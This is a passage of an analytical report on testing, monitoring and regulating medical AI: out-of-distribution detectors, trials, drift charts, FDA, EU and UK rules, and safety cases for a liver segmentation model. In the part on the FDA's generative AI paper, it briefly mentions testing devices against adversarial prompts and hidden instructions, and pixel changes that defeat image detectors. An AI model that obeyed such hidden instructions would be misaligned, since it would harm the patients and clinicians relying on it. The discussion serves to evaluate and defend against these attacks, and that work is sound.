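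Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, recorded how nurses answered COMPOSER's alerts after it went into use at two emergency departments in San Diego. For more than half of the alerts, nurses said they would notify a doctor immediately, and they closed only 5.9% without a response. Each nurse received only about 1.65 alerts per month, so the study is weak evidence of how staff would respond to a detector that interrupts them every day. The results also don't separate out the indeterminate patients, so how staff treat them remains an open question.

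Researchers can test how users respond to flags more directly by planting model failures in supervised sessions or simulations and showing the flag for a random half of them. They should measure how often users correct the failure, how long they take, and what they do when the flag is wrong. The test should also include failures that the detector misses, because users may check less carefully once they rely on it. These studies should start before the detector's accuracy is settled. *Artificial Intelligence, Multi-Omics, and Multimodal Integration in Precision Radiotherapy* advises studying from the start how clinicians review and override recommendations.

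### Why better outcomes are hard to show

Boussina and colleagues found that 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital in the five months after COMPOSER's introduction, compared with a forecast of 11.4% without it. But the death rate before its introduction was 10.3%, so more than half of the reported benefit comes from the forecast that deaths would otherwise have risen. The fall from 10.3% to 9.5% could easily be due to chance with these numbers of patients. Deaths fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. The study had no comparison group from the same period, and Boussina and colleagues say that it cannot establish cause.

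A randomised trial avoids this problem, but it may need a very large number of patients. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to AI-supported screening or to standard reading by two radiologists. The AI assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists and marked suspicious areas. The main outcome was the rate of interval cancers, which are those diagnosed between screenings.

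There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI (about 82 women) and 1.76 without it (about 93). The ratio of the two rates was 0.88 (95% confidence interval 0.65 to 1.18), so the data fit anything from a reduction of about a third to an increase of almost a fifth. The trial met its goal of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but it did not show that AI prevents interval cancers. The ecancer news article *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* nevertheless presented the 12% difference as a reduction.

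Sensitivity was significantly higher with AI (80.5% compared with 73.8%), and specificity was 98.5% in both groups. Sensitivity is easier to improve than the interval cancer rate, because it also rises when screening finds cancers that would never have caused harm. Even a difference in cancer detection required a large sample to establish. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that detection rates of 6.1 and 5.1 per 1,000 were not significantly different in the trial's interim analysis of 80,033 women.

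A standard formula shows how quickly the numbers grow. For rare outcomes with rates p₁ and p₂, a trial with an 80% chance of a significant result needs about

n = 7.85 × (p₁ + p₂) / (p₁ − p₂)²

patients in each group. The last two rows of the table are invented examples for a detector.

| Outcome | Rate per 1,000 without | Rate per 1,000 with | Patients in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interval cancer, at the Swedish rates | 1.76 | 1.55 | 590,000 |
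| Serious harm from a model failure | 0.36 | 0.09 | 48,000 |
| Model error left in the final report | 7.2 | 3.6 | 6,500 |

Even if a detector prevented three-quarters of serious harm, showing this would take a trial nearly as large as the Swedish one, and few manufacturers will run a trial of that size. A trial that counts uncorrected errors in final reports is more realistic and measures what a detector is supposed to change. Both groups should use the same clinical model, with the flags visible in one group and hidden in the other, because a comparison with no AI would mix the detector's effect with the model's. If the clinical model's benefit has not yet been shown, a third group without AI can test it.

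### Monitoring single cases and whole populations

Once the system is in routine use, a hospital needs alarms for single inputs and separate tests for population drift. When an alarm goes off, someone needs to look at that patient's case immediately. Drift tests check for changes in the stream of cases, and a positive result may lead the hospital to recalibrate, retrain staff or suspend the model.

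Stanford researchers developed a single-input alarm for commercial products whose inner workings are secret. Stanford Medicine's *New AI Monitoring Method Helps Convey When to Trust AI Predictions* explains that five separate models perform the same task as the product, and low agreement with its answer means the case needs a closer look. The researchers tested the method on more than 2,900 CT scans. AuntMinnie's *Stanford AIDE lab proposes radiology AI safety monitoring model* reports that they counted a flagged case as a false alarm if the product was right. By that definition, the alarm is meant to detect failures, so flagging an unfamiliar scan counts as a false alarm if the product's answer was correct.

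A hospital can also use the flags themselves to look for drift. Shashikumar and colleagues suggest tracking the weekly or monthly share of indeterminate cases and reviewing the model when it changes. A common tool for this is the cumulative sum chart, which adds up small excesses from day to day:

S_today = max(0, S_yesterday + x − k)

Here x is the day's number of flags and k is an allowance set a little above the usual number. Suppose a clinic normally has ten flags a day, sets k at 12.5 and investigates when S passes 15. If a deteriorating camera raises the average to 15 flags a day, S grows by about 2.5 a day and passes the limit after roughly six days. Each of those days may look normal on its own, since about one ordinary day in 13 has 15 or more flags.

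*Out-of-Distribution Detection and Radiological Data Monitoring Using Statistical Process Control* tested one set of methods on single images and on simulated streams of images. For single images, the sensitivity was 98% for other types of X-ray sent to a chest X-ray model and 85% for children's chest X-rays sent to a model for adults. In the simulated streams, control charts detected a change from adults to children within a day. So a detector that misses 15% of individual children's X-rays can still quickly show that a clinic has begun to send them. A smaller change takes longer to show on a cumulative sum chart because each day adds less to the sum.

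The 2024 simulation by Koch and colleagues, in which some changes took thousands of images to detect, tested only whether a shift had occurred. Roschewitz and colleagues have since worked on identifying the type of shift as well, distinguishing a change in how common a disease is from a change of scanner or a change in the patients' characteristics. These shifts need different responses. After a change of scanner, the model's accuracy needs to be checked and its threshold may need to be reset. A rise in disease may need no change to the model, but it will increase the number of positive results that staff have to handle.

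Live data are also noisier than simulations. In the silent trial by Kelly and colleagues, the results of both the AI and the human readers swung markedly from week to week. With only 73 cancers among 9,266 cases, a real fall in sensitivity would have been very hard to distinguish from chance variation. A hospital that monitors only its flags can miss a fall in sensitivity, because missed failures produce no flags, so it has to keep reading a random sample of unflagged cases. At the miss rate in the 10,000-scan example, reading 50 a week would find a missed failure about once every six weeks.

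Hospitals know about some changes in advance and have no reason to wait for a chart to detect them. *Post-deployment monitoring and safety reporting of AI medical imaging devices*, guidance from Britain's Royal College of Radiologists, includes an appendix on the effects of software and scanner updates. Before such an update, a hospital can return the system to silent mode, repeat the test with the new scanner or software, and show clinicians flags and results again only if the system passes.

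## What regulators ask for and what they have accepted

Manufacturers can legally sell medical AI without running most of the tests described so far. Device law in the United States, the European Union and Britain requires evidence that a product is safe and works for its intended use, but the manufacturer usually chooses the safeguards. None of the three has a general rule requiring an OOD detector or a mathematical certificate. The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring defences against adversarial inputs, but its requirements for AI in medical devices do not yet apply.

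| Text | Status | What it asks for on unfamiliar or altered inputs |
|---|---|---|
| US device law | In force | Evidence for the intended use |
| FDA guidance on AI-enabled device software | Issued in draft in January 2025; not binding | Validation on the intended patients, and attention to attacks on inputs |
| FDA discussion paper on generative AI | Comments closed in October 2026 | Possible tests of scope limits, deferral and adversarial prompts |
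| EU Medical Device Regulation | In force | Reliable performance, risk control and monitoring after sale |
| EU AI Act | High-risk requirements not yet in application for devices | Robustness, human oversight and, where appropriate, measures against adversarial examples |
| UK Medical Devices Regulations | In force | Safety in the intended use, and monitoring after sale |

### Routes to the American market

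The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has three main routes to market for medical devices. In the most common, called 510(k), the manufacturer shows that its product is substantially equivalent to a device already on sale, called the predicate. The De Novo route is for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and premarket approval is for the riskiest devices. More than 96% of AI devices come through 510(k), according to American Hospital Association comments reported in 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA to Adopt Risk-Based Oversight*.

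Comparison with a predicate gives manufacturers little reason to add a detector, because if the predicate has none, a new product can usually be equivalent without one. The FDA can set extra conditions for a type of device, and for radiology triage software it requires labelling that describes when the device may fail, such as on poor-quality images. But a warning in a manual works only if the user remembers it and recognises the situation.

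The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled device software recommends that manufacturers describe their data, validate the device on the patients it is meant for and plan how to monitor it after sale. Its examples of security threats include evasion, in which someone alters an input to make the model err. A reviewer could therefore ask about such attacks, but the draft specifies no attack method, limit on pixel changes or pass mark. FDA guidance doesn't bind manufacturers, who may satisfy the law in another way.

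A detector's threshold may have to change after sale, and some changes to a device need a new submission. To avoid a new submission, a manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP) along with the product. The plan lists the intended changes, how the manufacturer will test them and what risks they bring. The FDA accepted the first such plans as early as 2020, several years before Congress explicitly authorised them, according to the law firm Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). A plan could cover resetting a detector's threshold at each hospital. In the liver CT study, resetting the threshold this way would have removed most of the false alarms on outside scans.

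Repeated updates create a statistical problem that the FDA has not solved. The FDA's *Performance Evaluation Methods for Evolving Artificial Intelligence (AI)-Enabled Medical Devices* calls for ways to reuse evaluation datasets safely under a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Suppose a worthless update has a 5% chance of passing a test by luck. If a manufacturer tests 20 such updates and the results are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 64%. Reusing test cases also lets developers tune the product to those cases, so a pass is weaker evidence that the product will work on new patients.

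FDA laboratories are also working on OOD detection. FDA's *Methods and Tools for Effective Postmarket Monitoring* lists a project on detecting OOD inputs, alongside projects on data drift and on monitoring models across several sites. The FDA explains that data a model did not encounter during development can lead to unexpected outputs. The work is meant to produce tools for manufacturers and clinicians, but it does not require anyone to use them. The project description sets no target for sensitivity or false alarms.

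### Input checks in authorised products

Some authorised products already check their inputs. The FDA authorised IDx-DR in 2018 to detect diabetic retinopathy without a specialist reading the photographs. The software first judges whether the photographs are good enough to analyse. In the trial that supported its authorisation, it returned a result for about 96% of the participants whose photographs human graders at a reading centre could grade.

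A quality check rejects only some of the images a detector is meant to reject, because a sharp photograph of an unlisted retinal disease passes it. The authorisation excludes some other unfamiliar inputs by limiting use to adults with diabetes who have no earlier diagnosis of retinopathy, and by specifying the camera. Staff have to follow those limits unless other software enforces them.

A manufacturer can also limit what the AI is allowed to decide. *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), from Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies obtain clearance, describes an UpDoc product that the FDA cleared in December 2025. A language model talks with the patient, a fixed protocol runs within that conversation, and a clinician supervises. This design prevents the model from inventing a treatment, but the model could still misunderstand a patient and pass the protocol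 a wrong value.

It is unclear whether this product counts as generative AI. A government spokesperson told MedTech Dive in 2026 that the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices with an AI component, none of them generative. In 2024 the FDA used the term for devices in which generative methods are integral to the output or functionality. Perhaps the agency does not regard UpDoc's conversational layer as integral.

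A hospital cannot tell from any of these examples how well a detector works. Manufacturers have no general duty to publish a detector's sensitivity and false alarm rate, so a buyer has to ask for both, and for the kinds of input used to measure them.

### How much clinical evidence cleared devices have

Lunde (2026) searched for clinical evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. The search linked FDA records and a radiology catalogue to a trial registry and a database of publications.

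| Evidence found | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Linked to a registered prospective trial | 34 | 2.5% |
| Posted trial results | 12 | 0.9% |
| Peer-reviewed publication | 12 | 0.9% |
| Evaluated on patient-centred outcomes, such as death or readmission | 3 | 0.2% |

Most of the studies (62%) were observational, and many used small groups of similar patients or excluded vulnerable people. Lunde blames weak financial incentives, the reliance on predicate devices and the difficulty of running trials at several centres.

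The other 1,323 devices may still have been tested. A search that links product names to registry entries can miss a trial registered under another name, and many manufacturers test on stored scans. *Generalization Uncertainty in AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (Coleman, 2026) cites a study of 903 AI devices in which about half had a reported clinical performance study when authorised. For a quarter, the public information stated that no such study had been done.

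The small number of outcome trials is partly understandable, since such a trial can need tens of thousands of patients, and few people would expect a mortality trial of the AI devices that only reduce image noise. The scarcity of prospective trials of any kind is harder to defend, because a hospital can measure accuracy on live cases with far fewer patients.

Coleman also cites an analysis of 950 AI devices, 60 of which had a total of 182 recall events. Of these events, 109 involved diagnostic or measurement errors. Devices without validation had more recalls per device. That supports asking for validation, although companies that skip it may also be careless in other ways. Recall counts also leave out failures that nobody noticed.

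### The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper

Generative AI makes premarket testing harder because a device that accepts free text can receive an almost unlimited range of inputs. On 18 August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, on how it might regulate such devices. The paper is not guidance, changes no policy and leaves open whether the agency has the legal power to do what the paper describes. The law firm Covington expects formal policy to take months or years. The FDA's earlier work on AI devices began with a discussion paper in 2019, followed by an action plan in 2021 and the main guidance years later.

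The paper would rank a device's functions on two scales. One measures how independently the function acts, from giving information, to directing the user towards an action, to acting under supervision, to acting alone. The other measures how much harm relying on a wrong output could cause. Innolitics reports some of the paper's examples. Advice to put hydrocortisone on poison ivy ranks low, while advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care ranks high, though both are only information. Autonomously prescribing antibiotics for a confirmed throat infection ranks below autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

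*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) compares the two scales with ISO 14971, the standard for managing risk in medical devices, which considers the probability and severity of harm. The comparison is useful but limited, because independence affects how likely a person is to catch an error, not how often the device makes one. Two autonomous devices could have the same position on both scales even if one errs on 1% of cases and the other on 10%. The scales can therefore help decide how much evidence to demand, but only the evidence shows how risky a device is.

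#### Tests that resemble those for a detector

Under the FDA's approach, a manufacturer would first run non-clinical tests chosen from ten areas. Several of these areas, as Innolitics describes them, overlap with OOD detection. One covers whether a device stays within its scope under adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and hidden instructions in its inputs. Another, in which false confidence is a safety failure, covers when the device should defer to a clinician. A third covers whether the device answers consistently when someone repeats or rephrases a question.

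Over-refusal counts as a failure, so a device could not pass simply by refusing often. The FDA also wants to consider missed and unnecessary referrals. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) lists the harms of referring too readily as unnecessary care, wasted resources, patient anxiety and loss of trust over time. A detector's false alarms cause similar harms.

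Adversarial prompts differ from the pixel changes that defeat image detectors. A language model that reads both notes and scans could face both kinds of attack, so good results against adversarial prompts would not show that it resists altered images.

The manufacturer would then confirm performance under more realistic conditions. The five options are stored patient data, a silent trial, sessions with trained actors, clinicians' judgements of real cases and a prospective study, which not every device would need. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asks for examples of when a silent trial would be enough. The request is reasonable because a silent trial doesn't test how clinicians respond.

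#### Less evidence before sale, more monitoring afterwards

The most contested idea in the paper is that the FDA might accept more uncertainty before sale if the manufacturer monitors the device closely afterwards. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) lists the monitoring methods under discussion: repeated benchmark tests, clinicians' review of a sample of cases, and checks for drift or falling performance.

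Innolitics argues strongly for accepting less premarket testing in exchange for monitoring after launch. A premarket study measures one version of a model on one group of patients, months before launch, and its cost can bankrupt a small company. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted. Innolitics is a consultancy whose clients would save money under this policy, but its argument is sound, though incomplete. The London silent trial showed within two weeks that a threshold based on older images recalled too many women.

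However, monitoring finds failures only after patients have been exposed to them, unless the device's output stays hidden. Monitoring also has to include cases the detector did not flag. Of the methods under discussion, only having clinicians review a sample of cases would reliably do this, and it finds rare failures slowly. That delay could be dangerous if the device acts alone in emergencies.

The FDA may also lack the means to enforce monitoring after sale. Section 522 of the main US device law lets it order a manufacturer to collect data on a marketed device. Coleman (2025) reports in *Targeted Postmarket Surveillance* that the agency describes this power as limited and says it lacks the resources for a large expansion. Lenz says that the monitoring proposals may require new powers, and that in practice the FDA has been reluctant to let later data fill gaps in premarket evidence, even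 though existing guidance allows it for some devices. Before accepting less premarket evidence, the FDA should secure the power to suspend a device if its manufacturer fails to monitor it.

#### Responses to the paper

RAPS, a professional society for regulatory staff, reports in *GenAI* that the FDA received more than 500 comments. The Chamber of Commerce, which represents manufacturers and other businesses, supports the two scales but wants objective criteria and worked examples. It warns that without them, companies could place similar devices differently. It also opposes sharp boundaries between categories because they would encourage companies to design around a boundary instead of reducing risk. Covington points out that the paper does not specify how much evidence each position on the scales would need, or how the positions relate to existing device classes.

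The Chamber also argues that a device's rating should take into account any qualified person who reviews the output before it affects care. A manufacturer might then claim a lower rating for a product with an OOD detector because unusual cases go to a clinician, but the cases the detector misses would still go unreviewed. A lower rating would be justified only if tests showed how many failures remained among the cases the detector accepted.

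There is also disagreement about who should be responsible. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that healthcare providers are urging the FDA to hold developers accountable for safety and performance, arguing that developers are best placed to evaluate their products. A bioethicist interviewed by MedTech Dive agreed that vendors should keep their products working, but added that hospitals should vet the tools and use them responsibly. For a detector, the work is hard to divide because the developer has the training data and can repair the software, but only the hospital knows when it has bought a new scanner or started treating a different group of patients.

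Earlier consultations showed similar divisions. In January 2025, the industry group AdvaMed considered the FDA's existing tools sufficient, while the American College of Radiology wanted updated routes to market (Al-Faruque, 2025, *Stakeholders disagree over FDA’s regulatory approach to generative AI*). Later that year, the FDA asked how to measure AI devices in real use. RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices* reports the agency's view that stored data and fixed benchmarks do not effectively predict behaviour in changing clinical settings. In response, patients asked for stronger reporting, while device companies wanted the FDA to rely on its existing rules, according to MedTech Dive.

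### Europe and Britain

The EU's Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, places software that informs diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must therefore assess it before sale. The software must perform reliably and repeatably in its intended use, and the manufacturer must control risks and keep collecting evidence after sale. A notified body may ask how a product handles unsuitable images, but the regulation does not specify a check for them.

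The AI Act adds requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, including medical AI that needs a notified body's assessment. Article 15 requires resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies and, where appropriate, measures to prevent, detect and respond to inputs designed to make a model err. A manufacturer would need a good reason to ignore adversarial examples altogether, but the Act specifies no attack method or minimum detection rate. Technical standards are supposed to supply much of this detail.

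Under Article 14, on human oversight, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies and override its output, and they should stay aware of automation bias. An OOD detector could help them notice anomalies. It would not satisfy the whole article, because a reviewer with ten seconds per image cannot exercise much oversight even with a warning on the screen. The Act also requires manufacturers to monitor their systems after sale, and hospitals to assign competent people to oversee them.

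As adopted in 2024, the Act applies these requirements to medical devices from 2 August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing this to 2 August 2028 at the latest, partly because the technical standards were late. In December 2025 it also proposed revising device law so that the high-risk requirements would no longer apply directly to medical devices. The Medical Device Regulation's own duties do not depend on either proposal.

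Britain has no equivalent of the AI Act and regulates medical AI under the Medical Devices Regulations 2002. Stricter rules on monitoring after sale took effect in June 2025. Manufacturers must plan how they will monitor a device in use and must report serious incidents. Incident reports miss the same problems that recalls miss. In September 2025 the British regulator set up a national commission to advise on new rules for AI in healthcare.

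### Checking each patient's image, or certifying the device

Coleman works for the Paragon Health Institute, an American policy organisation, and opposes making certification compulsory. The 2026 paper proposes a voluntary service called Digital Similarity Analysis. Before a device runs, the service would compare the patient's image with the images used to train and test the device. If the image were an outlier, the physician could choose not to use the device, get a second check of its output, or rely less on the output.

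In effect, this is an OOD detector supplied as a separate service. It would score an image by combining its similarity to the whole training set, the share of training images that closely resemble it, its similarity to the test set, and its similarity to the closest test image. Coleman would give the test images more weight because the manufacturer used them to check the device's performance. Hospitals would upload images to the manufacturer or to a private cloud service, so the training data could stay confidential.

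The best argument for the proposal is that a patient can be unusual even when the training data represent that patient's age, sex and ethnic group well. Coleman contrasts the proposal with selective deployment, Vandersluis and Savulescu's 2024 suggestion that doctors use a model only for groups on which it performs well. Deciding by group could deny a useful device to a patient whose scan is ordinary. Comparing images could also detect differences caused by equipment or a technician's technique, and a standard software service might cost a rural hospital less than hiring consultants.

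Coleman presents the method as a hypothesis and says experiments are still needed to set its thresholds. The service would use general visual features instead of the device's own, to protect trade secrets and keep costs down. But in *OpenMIBOOD*, a detector that relied on basic image features picked up new equipment much more reliably than a new type of tumour. The proposed score also does not account for whether the device was right about the similar test images, so a scan that closely resembled one the device had misread would still be scored as familiar.

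The service could also take staff time, beyond the cost of its software. If a hospital runs 10,000 scans a year and the service flags 5% of them, staff have 500 extra cases to check, or about 42 hours of work at five minutes each. A rural hospital may have nobody free to check them. The scheme is also voluntary, so a manufacturer with narrow training data might stay out to avoid frequent flags that would expose the weakness. Coleman expects manufacturers to join because the service would reassure buyers, though those whose data are already broad seem most likely to do so.

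#### The case for independent certification

In independent certification, a laboratory measures a device's errors by running it on cases that the manufacturer did not supply and comparing its answers with experts' labels. If every product for the same task takes the same test, hospitals can compare them. Such testing goes further than a typical European assessment, in which a notified body mainly examines the manufacturer's own evidence.

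Coleman's objections are mostly practical. The laboratory needs varied data from many patients and machines and experts to label it, and poorer hospitals may end up bearing the cost. A certificate of this kind also describes one version of a device at one time, and it does not show whether a particular patient's scan is unusual. These limits are real, although Coleman gives no cost figures for certification or for the similarity service. Coleman accepts that certification could be combined with monitoring after sale, which would partly answer the objection about timing.

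A certification laboratory could collect 59 failures on scans from a new type of machine and use them to test several manufacturers' detectors, whereas a single hospital might need years to find that many. The laboratory would have to keep the cases secret and replace them regularly, or developers would tune their products to pass.

#### The case for stronger evidence before sale

Lunde wants readiness to depend on demonstrated benefit to patients, not on clearance alone. The best reason is that hospitals often treat clearance as a sign of quality, and those in poorer countries may adopt a cleared device without testing it on their own patients. Companies also have the most reason to run a study when they cannot sell the product without it, because once a device is on sale, a disappointing result can only reduce its revenue.

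Premarket evidence does become outdated, but that does not justify starting with very little. Requiring an outcome trial for every device would be excessive because such trials can need so many patients. For a product that issues results without review, a more reasonable minimum is a silent trial at several hospitals that reports the detector's misses and false alarms separately for each hospital.

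The similarity service would then need the same testing as any other detector. Before physicians relied on it, its supplier would have to show, at hospitals that had no part in its development, that it flags scans on which the device fails. If it passed, it could protect individual patients in a way that certification cannot.

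## Building the safety case

A silent trial can show how many failures a detector catches, and a certificate can prove that tiny changes will not hide certain images from it. A hospital still has to decide whether the whole system is safe enough to use. A safety case sets out the grounds for that decision in a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), which discusses safety cases for the most advanced AI systems, traces the first formal ones to Britain's nuclear industry in 1965. Developers are supposed to start the safety case when they start building the system and keep it up to date until the system goes out of use.

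### Claims, evidence and defeaters

A safety case has three main elements, which are claims, evidence and arguments, according to the FDA's *Infusion Pumps Total Product Life Cycle* (2014), guidance on pumps that deliver drugs and fluids to patients. A claim is a statement about the system, such as "the detector misses at most 5% of failed liver outlines". Evidence is information that bears on the claim, such as a study of local scans. The argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim. A broad claim is usually split into narrower ones until each is directly supported by evidence.

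Arguments also depend on assumptions. A study of last year's scans supports a claim about next year's only if the two sets are alike, and the safety case should include this assumption.

A defeater is a reason a claim may fail. *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2024) distinguishes three kinds. A rebutting defeater is a reason to think the claim is false, such as an audit in which the detector missed four of 30 failures. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the evidence, such as readers having seen the detector's flags before they labelled the scans. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the evidence supports the claim, even if the evidence is sound. If every scan in the study came from one hospital, the results may be correct but not apply to another.

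*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) explains that a safety case is incomplete until the team has either refuted each defeater or openly accepted it as a residual doubt. Teams have to accept some doubts, because nobody can rule out a disease that has not yet reached the region. But a team short of time could call any awkward defeater a residual doubt. *Defeater Cards* (2026) proposes recording each defeater's rationale, underlying assumption and severity, so that reviewers can check why the team dismissed it.

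### Which standards ask for a safety case

| Text | What it asks for | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 14971 | Risk management throughout a device's life | Third edition, from 2019 |
| DCB0129 (England) | Clinical risk management and safety documents from the manufacturer | 2018 version applies; under review |
| DCB0160 (England) | The same from the organisation that uses the product | 2018 version applies; under review |
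| FDA infusion pump guidance | A safety case in each submission | Final since 2014; not binding |
| AMLAS | A safety case for a machine-learning component | Voluntary |

ISO 14971 requires a manufacturer to identify hazards, estimate the probability and severity of harm, reduce the risks and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. The manufacturer sets its own criteria for "acceptable" and does not have to present the result as an argument. The standard ranks a safer design above a protective measure, and a protective measure above a warning in the manual. A detector is a protective measure, so if a liver model often cuts off enlarged left lobes, its manufacturer should try to fix the model before relying on a detector to catch the bad outlines.

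England's standards for health software require manufacturers to maintain clinical safety documentation, including a clinical safety case, and to appoint a clinical safety officer, according to NHS England's *National review of clinical risk management standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*. Health and care bodies currently have to "have regard to" the standards, which is a weaker duty than compliance. Changes to the law in July 2025 and February 2026 allow future versions to bind those bodies and their IT suppliers.

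The current versions of the digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160 contain little about AI. Focus groups that NHS England held in 2025 named AI governance as a gap and wanted stronger monitoring after installation. A public consultation closed on 11 September 2026, according to NHS England's *Review of digital clinical safety standards DCB0129 and DCB0160*, and a response is due before any revision.

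The FDA recommended safety cases for infusion pumps after reviewing injuries and recalls, many of which it traced to design problems that manufacturers could have corrected. The guidance covers only these pumps, but two of its recommendations suit a detector well. One is to make a separate argument, often called a confidence case, that the hazard analysis is complete. The other is to trace each hazardous situation to at least one control that the manufacturer has tested.

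#### AMLAS, a method for machine learning

None of these texts explains how to argue that a trained network is safe. Laher, Brackstone and colleagues (2022), in *Review of the Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems*, point out that regulators devised their frameworks for software that mostly follows written rules. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, published a method to fill this gap at the University of York. It has six stages:

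1. Scoping: work out how the model could contribute to harm in its setting.
2. Requirements: turn those hazards into measurable targets, such as a maximum share of missed failures.
3. Data: show that the training and test data suit the targets.
4. Learning: justify the choice of model and settings.
5. Verification: test the model independently on data that the developers did not use, and add mathematical proof where possible.
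6. Deployment: show that the model still meets its targets on the equipment where it will run, and monitor it.

At each stage, the team fills in a template argument, and it can return to an earlier stage if the result is poor. *Ergo, SMIRK is safe* applies the method to a car's emergency braking system for pedestrians and reports that the process yields 34 pieces of evidence. That system also has an OOD monitor, and *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (2026) cites it as an example of combining a safety case with checks that run during use.

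*Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems* applies AMLAS to the AI Clinician, which recommends doses of fluids and blood-pressure drugs for patients with sepsis. Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) write in *Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* that the first two stages were particularly challenging. Clinicians, developers and safety engineers had to agree on what counted as unsafe treatment before they could set any target.

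### A case for a liver model and its detector

Suppose a hospital wants to use a model like MD Anderson's to measure liver volume before surgery, along with the Pairwise Surface DSC detector, which flags a scan when the model's five networks outline the liver differently. The top claim of the safety case is that using the two together is acceptably safe for adults who have a liver CT at this hospital, and it splits into five subclaims.

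| Claim | Evidence that would support it | Defeater that would sink it |
|---|---|---|
| The intended use is clear and enforced | A written scope, and software that blocks scans outside it | Surgeons also use the outlines to plan tumour ablation |
| The team has identified the dangerous inputs | A hazard analysis by clinicians and engineers, checked against failures in a silent trial | The silent trial finds a common kind of failure that is not on the list |
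| The detector catches enough of them | A study of local scans that meets a target set in advance | All five networks make the same mistake on one type of liver |
| Staff act correctly on flags | Supervised sessions with planted failures | Staff dismiss many correct flags |
| Monitoring catches decline | Regular expert reading of unflagged scans, and a drill with simulated decline | Nobody reads unflagged scans |

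#### Intended use

Bennett and colleagues list several uses for liver outlines, including measuring volume, planning surgery and checking whether an ablation destroyed enough tissue around a tumour. An error of a few millimetres in the outline near one tumour barely changes the volume but could make an incomplete ablation look complete. Evidence for one use therefore doesn't transfer to the other. NHS Digital's *Healthcare supplementary guidance for Assurance of Machine Learning*, a companion to AMLAS, advises manufacturers to state the intended use and its limits from the outset, so that nobody extends the product to unsafe uses.

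#### Dangerous inputs

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) distinguishes inputs outside a system's intended domain from inputs inside it that the model handles badly, because it had too little training data for them or learned them poorly. At this hospital, a child's scan is outside the domain, while a scan of an adult's liver with a blocked vein is inside it, but the model may outline the liver badly.

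The hazard list can start with published failures. Bennett and colleagues report failures involving enlarged lobes and cysts, and cite an earlier study in which the only unacceptable liver outlines were on scans with stents or with fluid in the abdomen. NHS Digital recommends including clinicians in identifying hazards and using structured "what if" questions. A surgeon might ask what happens if the patient has already had part of the liver removed, which an engineer might not think of.

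The list of hazards will still be incomplete. Paterson and colleagues report that when a team applied AMLAS to a prostate cancer system, deployment revealed hazards that the design stages had missed. In one, the software correctly identified cancer but marked too little of the affected tissue.

#### Detector performance

Hodge and colleagues recommend replacing an aim such as "a robust detector" with a measurable requirement. For example, the hospital could require the detector to miss at most 5% of failures while flagging at most 15% of good outlines. Existing evidence does not support the 5% limit, because the results of the liver study are compatible with a miss rate as high as 15.3%. The hospital can either test the detector on more failures or claim only that it misses at most 15.3% of them and show that the resulting risk is acceptable.

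Disagreement between networks also cannot reveal a structure that none of them outlined, as happened with dozens of structures in *IMPACT-Seg*. A simple rule that flags any scan with no liver outline, or an implausibly small one, would cover the extreme case. It cannot replace the detector, because a structure's size was a weak guide to failure in the same study, with an AUROC of 0.57 to 0.70 within size categories, compared with 0.89 to 0.95 for disagreement.

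#### Staff responses

*Safety design guidelines for clinician–AI interaction in computer-aided diagnosis systems* argues that assurance focused on the AI function, including AMLAS, does not fully address how clinicians interact with the AI. Two hazards on the FDA's list for pumps apply directly to a detector's flags: warnings so frequent that users ignore them, and warnings too vague to act on.

A flag may be easier to act on if it shows where the problem is. Bennett and colleagues made colour maps of the model's uncertainty for a scan with extensive metastases, and the maps highlighted areas that the model had left out. This is one example, and the maps came from detectors that performed worse than the best one, so the hospital would have to test whether such maps help.

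#### Monitoring

Paterson and colleagues distinguish monitoring whether a model meets its requirements from monitoring whether those requirements are still right. If surgeons began to remove larger parts of the liver, an error in volume that was once harmless could become dangerous, even though the model and its scores had not changed. Regular meetings with the surgeons would reveal this change in practice, which a control chart would miss.

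*Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* describes Assess-AI, an American College of Radiology service that derives likely diagnoses from radiology reports and compares them with AI results across many facilities. This works for findings that radiologists write down. They rarely note whether software outlined the liver correctly, so this hospital would still need experts to check a sample of outlines.

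### Where a certificate fits

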